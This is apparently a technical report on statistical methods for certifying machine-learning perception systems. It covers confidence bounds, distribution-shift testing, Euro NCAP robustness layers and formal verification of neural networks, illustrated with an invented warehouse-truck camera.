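NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The usual standard error, based on the spread of scores across questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Certification is almost always about generalized accuracy,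 because a system in use encounters cases that are not in the test set, but generalized accuracy covers only cases similar to those in the test.

NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can give each question its own difficulty. It tested this method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it gives similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but requires more assumptions. The method can also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The language models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables and a task about logical fallacies, but on the table task their answers to the same question were more consistent and their accuracy varied more between questions. The developers of a camera could presumably use the same method with a separate effect for each worker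 and each warehouse.

Repeated runs cost money, and some researchers are trying to reduce how many are needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to a few runs per task and reports that five runs give results close to a reference based on 80 runs. Even with fewer runs per task, an evaluator still needs enough different tasks.

### Small groups and the best of several results

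Results for groups of people rest on fewer cases than the overall score. The invented camera in the earlier example missed 47 of the 450 shorter people in lit aisles, or 10.4%. The interval is about 7.6% to 13.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the 0.5% rate for everyone else. But the melanoma study with three cameras had only about 16 participants who were not white. Even if the software had made no errors for them, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would have been 17%. An assessor should treat such a result as missing evidence, not as evidence of equal performance.

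When many groups are tested, some will look worse by chance. If a system performs equally well for 20 groups and the developers run an independent test for a difference in each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of chatbots, corrects its main tests for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. That suits research, but in certification a single wrong pass can lead to an injury, so a stricter correction seems better.

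The danger is greatest when a provider reports only its best result. In the earlier example, 20 versions of the camera each had a true miss rate of 12%, but the best of them missed 16 of the 200 people in the yard (8%) by chance. The ordinary interval for that result is 4.2% to 11.8%, which excludes the true rate. Repeating a test has the same effect. A product exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14.

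The best remedy is to choose a version and then test it once on new data. Otherwise, the provider can divide the permitted 5% by the number of attempts (the Bonferroni correction). With 20 attempts, each is allowed 0.25%, and the zero-failure bound rises from about 3/n to 6/n. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% then takes 5,989 failure-free cases instead of 2,995.

A provider does not need this correction if the product must pass every test. Suppose the invented camera has a separate limit in each cell and must meet all of them at 95% confidence. A camera that exceeds the limit in the yard has at most a 5% chance of passing there, regardless of its results in the aisles. The extra tests make it harder for a good camera to pass, so the provider should plan for more images in each cell.

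### How far a car would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. They asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

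| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

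The first row is the zero-failure bound again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. The figures in the last row are too low because they treated the human rate as exactly known.

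*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula. The other estimates for deaths use the normal distribution, but they assume dozens of deaths or more, enough for a reasonable approximation. A more serious limitation is that the calculation treats all miles alike. Lin and colleagues point out that a crash count supports a safety claim only together with a measure of exposure from the same operating domain.

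The invented truck shows why manufacturers use component tests. Its risk budget is 3 serious injuries per 100,000 truck-years, so showing directly that it meets the budget would take about 100,000 truck-years without a serious injury, or a century for a thousand trucks. Showing that the camera misses fewer than 3% of pedestrians takes only 99 independent pedestrians if it misses none, and a few thousand if its miss rate is close to 3%. Relying on this smaller test depends on the provider's assumption about how often only the camera can prevent an injury, which the image test cannot check.

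### What prior evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything that engineers know about a car before its first test drive. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. An assessor states a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin does not consider their figures outdated and expects a Bayesian version to give similar ones. A researcher in the same discussion, who had worked on such a version, considers it more realistic to ask what driving adds to the claims that engineers could already make. The researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand.

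Choosing the prior is difficult because, when a test has no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior's shape, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses two statements: the assessor is θ confident that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and the rate cannot be lower than some very small value. Many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the required bound p.

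After n cases without failure, this worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate only just above p, where a bad system is hardest to recognise. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The formula gives 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it gives 476 million. Ladkin is therefore right about the scale of the problem, although a fourfold reduction could matter a lot to a manufacturer. For a less demanding claim, prior evidence can make testing practical. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 0.01%, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 830 failure-free cases instead of 2,995.

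The saving is justified only if the prior confidence is, and that confidence has to come from evidence other than the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A separate laser scanner on a truck might qualify. If the hypothetical camera's neural network is the only protection, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence. The two statements also cannot support a claim of a rate better than the engineering goal, however long the test runs. Failures add many miles to the test. After 43 deaths, showing a rate about 20% below the human one takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

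Another assumption is that test runs are independent. Failures often cluster, because a vehicle can stay in difficult conditions for a while or an error can corrupt the software's internal state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor assign a probability to dependence between successive runs. If the assessor has too little confidence in the system beforehand, a growing record without failures eventually lowers that confidence, because a very long run of successes may only mean that the system has spent the whole time in easy conditions, such as a truck driving for months through a nearly empty warehouse.

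In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find the same effect for a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. They also show that incomplete records can make a supposedly conservative method too optimistic. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, restoring 95% confidence can take a thousand times more failure-free operation than if the log records only that a failure occurred. Under weaker prior assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation restores that confidence. The invented truck's log should therefore at least distinguish missed pedestrians from false stops.

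A software update raises a further problem, because the evidence comes from the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test results that support a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence to carry over. Suppose the old version of a car has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's engineering goal but knows the new version only by comparison. A camera maker who retrains the model every few months would need strong evidence that each new version is at least as good as the last, or would have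 to restart the count of test cases.

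## Testing under distribution shift

A confidence interval applies only to cases like those in the test. The interval around the hypothetical camera's weighted miss rate of 2.5% does not apply to a warehouse with mirrored walls, or to winter driving that leaves dried road salt on the lens. To find out how the camera performs in those conditions, its developers have to change the test conditions.

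### Kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Dust settles on the lens of the invented truck camera and blurs the people in its images |
| Changed prevalence | Clinics use a skin-lesion device on ordinary moles, although its maker tested it on suspicious ones |
| Changed relation between input and correct answer | An aircraft maker tightens its repair limits, so an inspection camera should now report a dent that it could ignore last year |
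| Changed group mix | A new customer for the invented camera employs many more people shorter than 1.60 metres |
| Drift over time | A warehouse's lamps dim over several years, and its owner replaces them one by one with lamps of another colour |

A provider can often calculate the effect of a change in prevalence or group mix from existing results. In DermaSensor's study, 14% of the lesions were malignant, and about one positive result in six was correct. If only 2% had been malignant and the device had kept its sensitivity and specificity, about one in 42 would have been correct. At a site where 40% of the staff are shorter than 1.60 metres, the invented camera's miss rate in lit aisles would rise from 1% to 0.4 × 10.4% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 4.5%.

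This calculation doesn't work for the dusty lens, because the test set has no dusty images. Testing the aircraft inspection camera requires new labels, even for old photographs. Drift can involve any of the other changes, and developers can detect it only with data from a later period.

### Holding out whole sites, devices or periods

The most direct test uses real data from a place that contributed nothing to training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets for this purpose in *WILDS*. Each case is labelled with its domain, such as the hospital, camera or country it came from. In most of the data sets, the training and test cases come from different domains, and developers tune on a further group of domains rather than on the test domains.

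The Camelyon17 data set tests whether models can recognise tumours in image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Models had an accuracy of 93.2% on new patches from the hospitals used in training and 70.3% on patches from another hospital. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. The iWildCam data set contains photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The average F1 score across 182 species categories fell from 47.0% on cameras used in training to 31.0% on other cameras.

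These results are dated, because they describe the standard image models of 2020. They also overstate how often performance drops at a new site, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which it dropped substantially and left out others in which it did not, including one on recognising objects in driving images from different locations.

The size of a drop can also be misleading, because the test images from the new site may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields, where wheat grows more densely in some regions and dense wheat is hard for any model. They therefore recommend keeping the test images the same and changing the training data. A model trained only on other countries scored 49.6% on the wheat test images, and one whose training data included some images from the test countries scored 63.3%. The gap of 13.7 points is a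 fair estimate of how much the shift lowers the score. The comparison for Camelyon17 lacks this control, so part of its 23-point drop could come from difficult slides.

A provider can hold out time periods in the same way. Koh and colleagues trained models on satellite images of buildings and land use from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. The lowest accuracy in any region of the world was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data also included recent images.

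Holding out sites reveals problems that nobody thought to list, which is its main advantage over the other designs. But it does not identify their causes, and each site counts as only one example. Suppose the maker of the invented camera tests it in five new warehouses. If those warehouses and the next customer's are random draws from the same population, there is a one-in-six chance that the camera will perform worse at the next customer's warehouse than at any of the five. With 19 warehouses, the chance is one in 20. The result also applies only to the trained model that was tested. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training for Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so a retrained model needs its own test.

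### Synthetic corruptions at graded severity

Developers can also damage the images they already have. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made this systematic with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise;
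- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. The tester takes a classifier that has not trained on these corruptions and measures its error rate E on the original images and on each version. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the tester divides by the error rates A of AlexNet, an early neural network. For corruption c, the corruption error is

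CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where the numbers stand for the severity levels. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can have a low mean corruption error (mCE) simply because it is accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each classifier's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images before taking the ratio. Suppose fog raises a classifier's error rate from 24% to an average of 60%, and AlexNet's from 44% to 80%. The corruption error is 60 / 80 = 75%, but the relative corruption error is 36 / 36 = 100%. Fog adds 36 percentage points to both error rates, so the classifier's advantage in fog comes entirely from its lower clean error rate.

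They found much the same pattern in real classifiers. ResNet-50, the best of the seven in their main comparison, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%, but relative robustness had hardly changed between the two models. All seven classifiers are now obsolete, and their scores matter here only as an illustration of the method.

For certification, the graded corruptions are more useful than the mCE. The mCE measures errors relative to AlexNet's, so it cannot show whether a product meets an absolute limit. It also weights all 15 corruptions equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often corruptions occur in the real world. The maker of the invented camera could leave out the frosted glass corruption, add dust and scratches, and weight the results by the operational profile.

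*ImageNet-C* also leaves out some common problems. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticises it for having no occlusions, translations or rotations. ImageNet-P, a companion set by Hendrycks and Dietterich, includes small shifts and rotations but not occlusions, such as a person half hidden behind a pallet. Its images come in sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. Its main measure is the flip probability, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the classifier's answer changes. This needs no labels, so a camera maker could calculate something similar on ordinary footage to find detections that flicker.

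The MLEAP Consortium's report for EASA distinguishes changes at the level of pixels, domain, object, scene and scenario, and suggests linking them to the ODD. Noise on the invented camera's sensor is a change in pixels, a crouching driver is a change in an object, and a person who steps out from behind a lorry and turns back is a change in the scenario. Corrupting stored images covers pixel changes well but hardly covers scenario changes. It is also uncertain whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural changes. Because the corruptions are random, they do not show how a system responds to the worst possible disturbance.

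### Simulation and physical trials

In a simulator, developers can change the object or the whole scenario, and they know the correct answer for every image. Simulation is especially useful for tests that are too dangerous to run physically. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, excludes some high-speed scenarios from its routine track tests because they could damage equipment or injure staff. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) requires manufacturers who claim good performance in these scenarios to support the claim with simulations or their own track data.

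A simulator can reproduce only the effects its programmers modelled, so developers have to check it against reality. Suppose the makers of the invented camera add artificial rain to dry images from the yard, and the camera misses 15% of the people. In real rain, it missed 12 out of 50, or 24%. The artificial rain looks too easy, but the interval around the real-rain rate runs from about 12% to 36%, so the true rate could still be 15%. To validate the simulator, the developers need more images taken in real rain, which they had hoped to avoid collecting.

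Physical trials test the whole product, including its lens, software and brakes. In a trial published in January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied how clothing and street lighting affect automatic braking for pedestrians. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The new trial also used clothing designed to be conspicuous, such as a reflective jacket. Three 2023 cars drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road, with no road lighting or with 10 or 20 lux on the crossing.

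The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore clothing with reflective material (Zino, 2025, *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*). The Honda had previously earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test, and the Subaru the top rating, "superior".

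The trial matters for the invented camera because many warehouse workers wear reflective vests. The result is a good reason to test the camera on people in these vests as well as people in dark coats, whom its developers might expect to be harder to detect. But physical trials are slow and expensive, so a laboratory can try only a few outfits, light levels and cars, and someone has to suspect a problem before the laboratory can look for it.

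### Combined stresses

Most test programmes change one condition at a time, but in use several conditions often deteriorate together. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, point out that stresses interact, so a guarantee that holds under one may fail when a second is added. In their example, a damage-assessment system faces an unfamiliar kind of disaster with a broken sensor.

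Suppose dust on the lens raises the hypothetical camera's miss rate in the aisles from 1% to 2%, and dim light raises it from 1% to 3%. With both present, the rate would be 4% if the increases add and 6% if they multiply. But dust further reduces contrast that is already low in dim light, so the true rate might be 15%, and testing each condition separately would not reveal this.

Testing every combination of stresses is rarely feasible. Five stresses with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, which would require 625,000 images at 200 per combination. A well-chosen set of 25 combinations is enough to include every pair of levels of any two stresses. This takes 5,000 images and will reveal many strong interactions between two stresses, though it can miss a failure that occurs only when three or more stresses combine. The developers should add any combination they know to be common, such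 as darkness, rain and a dirty lens in a yard in November.

### Reporting the results

A single "robustness score" conceals most of what an assessor needs. A drop curve shows the miss rate at each severity. For the invented camera, severity could be the share of the lens that dirt covers:

| Lens covered | Lit aisles | Loading docks | Yard | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 2.5% |
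| 5% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 14% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 19% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 34% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 9% | 27% | 70% | 18.7% |

The average over the four dirty levels, 7.9%, does not represent the result at any one level. The curve shows that the camera tolerates a little dirt, but its performance falls quickly with more. The provider should also report the worst test cell, here the yard at 40%, where the camera misses seven people in ten. When there are many cells, the worst result is partly due to chance, so the provider should include a confidence interval and perhaps repeat the test on new images.

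The curve also helps to set the point at which the system should stop relying on the camera. The best estimate is that the weighted rate crosses the 3% limit when dirt covers about 6% of the lens. But with as many images as in the original test, the one-sided 95% upper bound is already about 3.3% at 5% cover. On this evidence, the provider can justify operation only with a clean lens and needs more images from the yard to justify operation with a dirty one.

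Beyond that point, the system has to respond safely, for example by slowing the truck to walking pace and warning the driver that the lens needs cleaning. Switching off the camera without telling the driver would be worse than leaving it on, because the driver would still expect it to help.

### Recognising inputs outside the ODD

A system can hand over at the right moment only if it can detect that moment. Some conditions are easy to measure directly. A light sensor can check whether a warehouse is darker than the 5 lux minimum in the invented truck's ODD, and the truck already measures its speed. For other conditions, developers use an out-of-domain detector, software that estimates whether an input differs too much from the model's training data. The detector may use the model's confidence or the input's distance from that data. Confidence is the weaker signal, because a model can assign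 high confidence to wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can have identical test scores even though one can fail in use, which is why such monitors matter. Suppose the models differ only in that one also reacts to a feature that is always zero in the test data, such as a signal that a sensor sends only when it is faulty. Both give the same outputs throughout the test, so their accuracy, calibration and every other score are the same. Once the feature appears in use, one of them can fail. The researchers conclude that assessors must also inspect how a model reaches its decisions. An assessor could instead add the faulty-sensor case to the test, but only if someone has thought of it.

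Their own monitor uses only unlabelled inputs. On texts about climate change, its warnings correlated closely with errors up to six years later (rank correlation 0.90). When the system used these warnings to decide when to decline to answer, its error rate fell by 28%. An assessor should read such a figure together with the share of inputs declined, since a system can lower its error rate by declining more inputs.

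The provider should report both how often a monitor misses inputs from outside the ODD and how often it raises false alarms about inputs from inside the ODD. Suppose the invented truck's monitor checks the lens once a minute and wrongly reports dirt in 1% of checks. An eight-hour shift has 480 checks, so the driver gets about five false warnings, more than twice the camera's two false stops.

Suppose also that dirt covers 40% of the lens during 2% of encounters with pedestrians, and that the lens is otherwise clean. Without a monitor, the weighted miss rate is 0.98 × 2.5% + 0.02 × 18.7% = 2.8%. If the monitor detects 90% of the dirty cases, the rate falls to about 2.5% in the encounters that the camera still handles. The driver has to handle the other 3% or so, which makes the truck safer only if the driver notices the warning and sees the pedestrian.

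A monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test examples. A monitor that detects mud on a lens every time may miss a thin film of oil. Developers should therefore test it on kinds of input they did not use to build it. A monitor also needs a separate test for difficult conditions inside the ODD, because it may correctly report that a wet night in the yard is within the ODD even though the camera misses 24% of the people there.

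### Euro NCAP's variations

Euro NCAP has varied its standard test scenarios since January 2026. Its scheme is one of the most detailed current examples of testing a product under changed conditions, although Euro NCAP is not a certification authority and cars can be sold without its rating.

Each scenario, such as an adult crossing from the near side, is a grid of vehicle speeds and impact points. The manufacturer first predicts the result in every cell, on a colour scale from green (full points) to red (none). The grid has a standard range and a harder extended range. On top of these come "robustness layers", which change one aspect of the scenario:

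- Decision and control layers change how the driver or the other road user moves. In the near-side crossing, for example, the pedestrian may walk at 8 km/h instead of 5, start 25% closer to the impact point or approach at a different angle.
- Perception layers change what the sensors receive, for instance through different clothing, rain, fog, low sun, headlamp glare or roadside clutter.

The requirement depends on how the test is changed. If the pedestrian moves 2 km/h slower than usual, the car must do at least as well as in the standard test. If the pedestrian moves 3 km/h faster, any colour except red is enough. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the layouts so that different laboratories run the same test.

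The layers have a small effect on the score. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, about 80% of the points for frontal collisions come, as a general principle, from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from the layers. The near-side crossing has ten applicable layers, so each is worth roughly 1% of that scenario's points. A car gets layer points only in scenarios where it has earned at least half of the standard points.

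The checks are also limited to three randomly chosen tests in the standard range for each pedestrian scenario, and the laboratory adds one randomly chosen decision and control layer to them. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails for that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the test without it. A layer that fails in two pedestrian scenarios fails in all of them, which gives manufacturers a reason not to exaggerate. But if 20% of the predictions for a scenario were too optimistic, all three tests would still succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

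Six of the ten layers for the near-side crossing are perception layers. For these, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturers' own data from real driving, although it can order track tests for headlamp glare and clutter. This reliance is understandable for fog and low sun, which are hard to reproduce on a track. But clothing is easy to change, and the American trial shows how much it can matter.

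In early research on four cars, Palao and colleagues found that traffic cones beside the road or a parked car were enough to make some systems brake much less effectively. Changes in movement had a large effect more often than changes in perception. A summary of a Swedish project, Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, instead reports that environmental conditions mattered most when pedestrians cross. The two projects tested different variations on only a few cars, and Palao and colleagues consider it too early for strong conclusions.

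Accident records are a better basis for choosing test variations than ease of testing. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, found that something blocked the view in 41% of 1,017 German crashes in which a car going straight hit a crossing pedestrian. They also note that the 2026 rules add only one layer at a time, which limits how many causes of real crashes a test can include. For example, the scheme does not test a pedestrian in dark clothes stepping out from behind a van in the rain, which combines three changes.

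Euro NCAP addresses false alarms. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in certain tests, its manufacturer must show that the automatic braking system rarely brakes without reason in real driving.

The first two cars rated under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both received five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The stars alone do not show how well either car copes with the variations, because a car that failed every layer could still earn about 90% of the points for frontal collisions. For 2029 and beyond, Euro NCAP plans to have manufacturers declare ranges of speeds, impact points and angles, and to test combinations from those ranges while also varying light and weather.

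## Robustness to small perturbations and formal proof

Dirt, rain and darkness change an image in ways that people can see. A neural network can also change its answer after changes that nobody would notice, such as slightly lighter or darker pixels. A network f is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ within a distance ε (epsilon) of x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever the distance between x and x′ is at most ε

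For images, the distance is usually the largest change in any one pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows each pixel to move by up to two steps in either direction. Suppose the invented truck camera passes a grey patch of 100 × 100 pixels to its detector. Each pixel can then take five values, so the patch has 5^10,000 possible versions, a number with almost 7,000 digits and far too many to test one by one.

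A locally robust answer can still be wrong. If the detector misses a crouching driver in one image and in every image near it, the detector is locally robust on that image. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is both correct and locally robust.

### Random noise, worst-case search and proof

Tests with random noise estimate how often a nearby input changes the answer. A worst-case search looks for one nearby input that changes it, and a proof shows that no such input exists.

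Random noise and a deliberate attack can have vastly different effects, even when they change each pixel by the same amount. Suppose the detector's score for "person" were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each pixel by +ε or −ε, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about ε. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight moves the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε. If a shift of 20ε is enough to make the detector miss a pedestrian, a tester who uses random noise will practically never see the failure that an attacker can easily cause.

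Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave like weighted sums for small changes to the input, and attack programs exploit this. The standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the error most and makes that change. It then resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit, and repeats.

Developers used to test their defences with attacks they chose themselves, and many defences that looked strong later failed against better attacks. AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks, needs no tuning for each model, and the public ranking RobustBench uses it to compare models at the same ε. But accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more failures.

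An annual contest for verification tools, programs that prove or disprove properties of networks, shows that gradient search can miss many counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 60 problems, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient search to find. A simple tool that relies on such a search found none of these counterexamples, while the contest's winner found 45.

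### Solvers and abstract interpretation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods (ISO, 2023), describes how developers model the network mathematically, state the requirement as a formula, and run a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

One kind of program, a solver, searches for an input within ε that breaks the requirement. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and its output is given by a linear equation in each. If every combination of cases leads to a contradiction, no such input exists and the requirement is proved. A network with 300 of these neurons has 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

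Abstract interpretation calculates with whole ranges of inputs. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each output x, and the final score is 1 plus the first neuron minus the second. The score is always 1. But a program that stores only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, calculates a score range of 0 to 2. If the requirement is a score above 0.7, the result is inconclusive.

The program can then split the range of x. If it splits the range into halves, the calculated score lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is still inconclusive. Splitting it into quarters narrows the score to between 0.75 and 1.25, which proves the requirement. More elaborate representations record that both neurons depend on x and would give the exact answer without splitting, but they need more computation. Galibert and colleagues call this a trade-off between precision and scalability. The best current tools combine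 calculated bounds with splitting.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for networks that are too large for these methods, but it changes the system. The product makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer:

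R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the normal distribution lies. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. An attacker could change one pixel by up to 58% of its range, or all 10,000 pixels of the truck's patch by about 1.5 steps out of 255 each, without changing the answer.

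Developers have to estimate p from samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to 0.95. A larger σ also increases R, but too much noise hides the pedestrian.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so the truck would have to run its detector on 10,000 copies of each image. At 30 images a second, that is 300,000 runs a second, which a vehicle computer probably could not handle. The method suits systems that do not need immediate results, such as software that analyses a medical scan overnight.

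### What the tools can prove today

In the 2026 contest, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the 24 problem sets vary widely:

| Problem set | Networks | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 collision-avoidance networks, 300 neurons each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
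| VGG-16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO | Object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | Two classifiers, up to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Three classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, and the transformers contain more complicated operations.

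The YOLO detector is the closest match to the truck camera. At least one of its boxes must still identify the object with enough confidence, whatever the perturbation. But its developers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network and trained it to resist attacks, and a high-definition camera image has about 770 times as many pixels as the detector's input image.

The traffic-sign networks classify between 82% and 96% of German road signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems. High accuracy is therefore no evidence of local robustness. The problems use only nine images, with permitted changes of 1 to 15 steps per pixel, so they do not establish how common such failures are.

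Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that ordinary classifiers label correctly well over 90% of the time. With ε = 2/255, a network trained for provable robustness classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network has the lower proved score but may be more robust, because the proved score depends on the verification tool as well as on the network.

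The tools contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a breakthrough or a bug, and the contest results don't show which, because the people who compiled the set had removed most problems with counterexamples. An assessor should therefore ask for the same result from a second, independently written tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

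### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu system keeps drones away from other aircraft. Its networks replace large lookup tables. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the drone and one other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice it can give, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict".

One of the ten requirements in the contest is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. A proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges, which no set of test cases could do. Early attempts to settle the ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

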